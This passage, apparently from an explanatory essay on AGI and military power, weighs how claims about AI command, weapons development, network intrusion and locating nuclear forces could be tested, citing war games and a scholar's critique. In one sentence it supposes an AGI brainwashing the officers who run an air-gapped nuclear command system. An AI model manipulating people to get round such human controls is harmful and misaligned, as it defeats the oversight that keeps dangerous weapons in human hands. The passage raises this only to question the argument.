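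AGI could plausibly help with the second of these by writing the software, manuals and training plans. It would help less with the first, because mines and factories take time to build. One manufacturer told Steckler that making drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because the government restricts Chinese parts in weapons. Officials would still have to agree to let an AGI reorganize their services, budgets and jobs, unless a war or a president forced them to.

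Some of these claims could be tested before a war, at least in part.

| Claim | Possible test | What the test would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An AI staff commands better than a human one | Matched forces in exercises, against an enemy commander free to improvise | How it copes with a real enemy's surprises |
| AI speeds up weapons development | Time and cost from first idea to use in the field | How soon an enemy finds a countermeasure |
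| AI can break into military networks | Attacks on a country's own air-gapped systems | Whether the enemy's systems have the same weaknesses |
| AI can find hidden nuclear weapons | Searches for a country's own submarines and launchers | Whether a strike would destroy every enemy weapon |
| Military superiority makes an enemy give in | None in peacetime | Nearly everything |

There are early results for the first row. Arquilla describes a 2019 war game at Fort Benning in which a small force with AI-run reconnaissance soundly beat a much larger attacker, and a 2020 contest in which an AI won all five simulated dogfights against an elite F-16 pilot. Both tested narrow skills, and the dogfight simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position, which a real enemy would try to hide. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority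 AI projects and has not reported on their progress.

The claims in the last two rows may remain impossible to settle. Fearon complains that advocates can answer any obstacle by giving AGI another power. If a country air-gaps its nuclear command system, they can say that AGI will learn to brainwash the officers who run it. He admits that he has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's five biggest problems if AGI could do this. He suggests starting with what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a coin toss, and working from there.
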